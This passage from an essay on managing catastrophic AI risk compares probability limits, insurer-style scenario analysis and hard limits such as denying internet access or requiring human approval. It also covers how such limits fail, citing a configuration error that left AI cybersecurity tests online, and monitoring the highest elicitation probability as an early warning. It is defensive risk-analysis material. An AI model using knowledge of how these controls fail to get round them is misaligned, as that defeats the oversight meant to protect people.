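The most direct alternative to a variance limit is a limit on the probability of catastrophe. A limit of one in a billion per use would reject policy A and accept the noisy but harmless policy B. Saeri and colleagues write that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. A probability limit applies directly to the outcome people want to prevent, and it doesn't let a designer offset a higher chance of ruin by making everyday results steadier.

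The limit must account for the number of queries. If a developer will accept a 1% chance of disaster over ten billion queries, the average chance per query must be no more than about one in a trillion. No ordinary test can confirm a figure that small. Forecasts based on elicitation probabilities can help with a specified behaviour, but the estimate for an unprecedented catastrophe rests largely on judgement. A precise limit can then give false confidence, as AIG's claim to be 99.85% confident of no losses did.

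Scenario analysis starts with what could go wrong. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has imagined yet. It proposes that one group write detailed scenarios and insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each. The proposal is based on a US programme that asks insurers to estimate their losses from imaginary terrorist attacks. One of the programme's scenarios specifies a street corner in Atlanta, the amount of radioactive material in a car bomb and the direction of the wind.

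Suppose an AI system has caused four incidents a year at an average cost of $10 million, so its record implies an expected loss of $40 million a year. If underwriters add an imagined disaster that would cost $100 billion once in a thousand years, the expected loss rises to $140 million a year. An estimate based only on the record would leave out most of that. Describing an imagined disaster in detail can also reduce exaggerated fears, because a scenario that requires many unlikely steps should get a low probability.

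Carpenter and colleagues support the proposal with a mathematical model but haven't tested whether it improves real estimates. UBS also had scenarios, and they were too mild. Keeping the scenario writers independent of the underwriters, as the paper recommends, should help, especially if neither group works for the developer. Decision-makers also need to see the scenarios themselves. A single expected loss would again hide the difference between ruin and ordinary losses, because the $100 billion disaster would look the same as ten more incidents a year at $10 million each.

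Developers can set hard limits without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. They can deny a system access to the internet, require a person to approve certain actions or, as Perrier suggests, keep a critical quantity well below a dangerous level. If the limit holds, it doesn't matter how fat the tail is beyond it. This makes hard limits the best choice for actions that are plainly irreversible and seldom necessary. But someone has to identify those actions in advance, and broad limits prevent useful work.

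A limit can also fail. Claude's cybersecurity tests were supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access and no one noticed at the time. Developers therefore need to test the limit and have a second one that doesn't depend on the same configuration.

Variance can still be useful as an early warning. In many systems with a threshold, the force that pulls the system back to its safe state weakens as the threshold gets closer. If small random shocks keep disturbing the system, its variance roughly doubles each time that force halves. Goldman Sachs acted on a comparable warning in December 2006, when repeated losses on its mortgage desk led it to cut its exposure in time. A developer who sees an agent's results become more erratic should likewise find out why before letting the agent continue.

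The absence of such a warning should be treated as very weak evidence of safety. A system can cross a threshold in one jump, with no period of growing fluctuations, and UBS got no useful signal from its super-senior tranches until it was too late to sell them. For language models, Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring the highest elicitation probability in actual use. Suppose that, among 100,000 queries with negligible elicitation probabilities, one rises to 10%. The standard deviation across the queries would still be only about 0.0003, but the highest probability would show the problem immediately.
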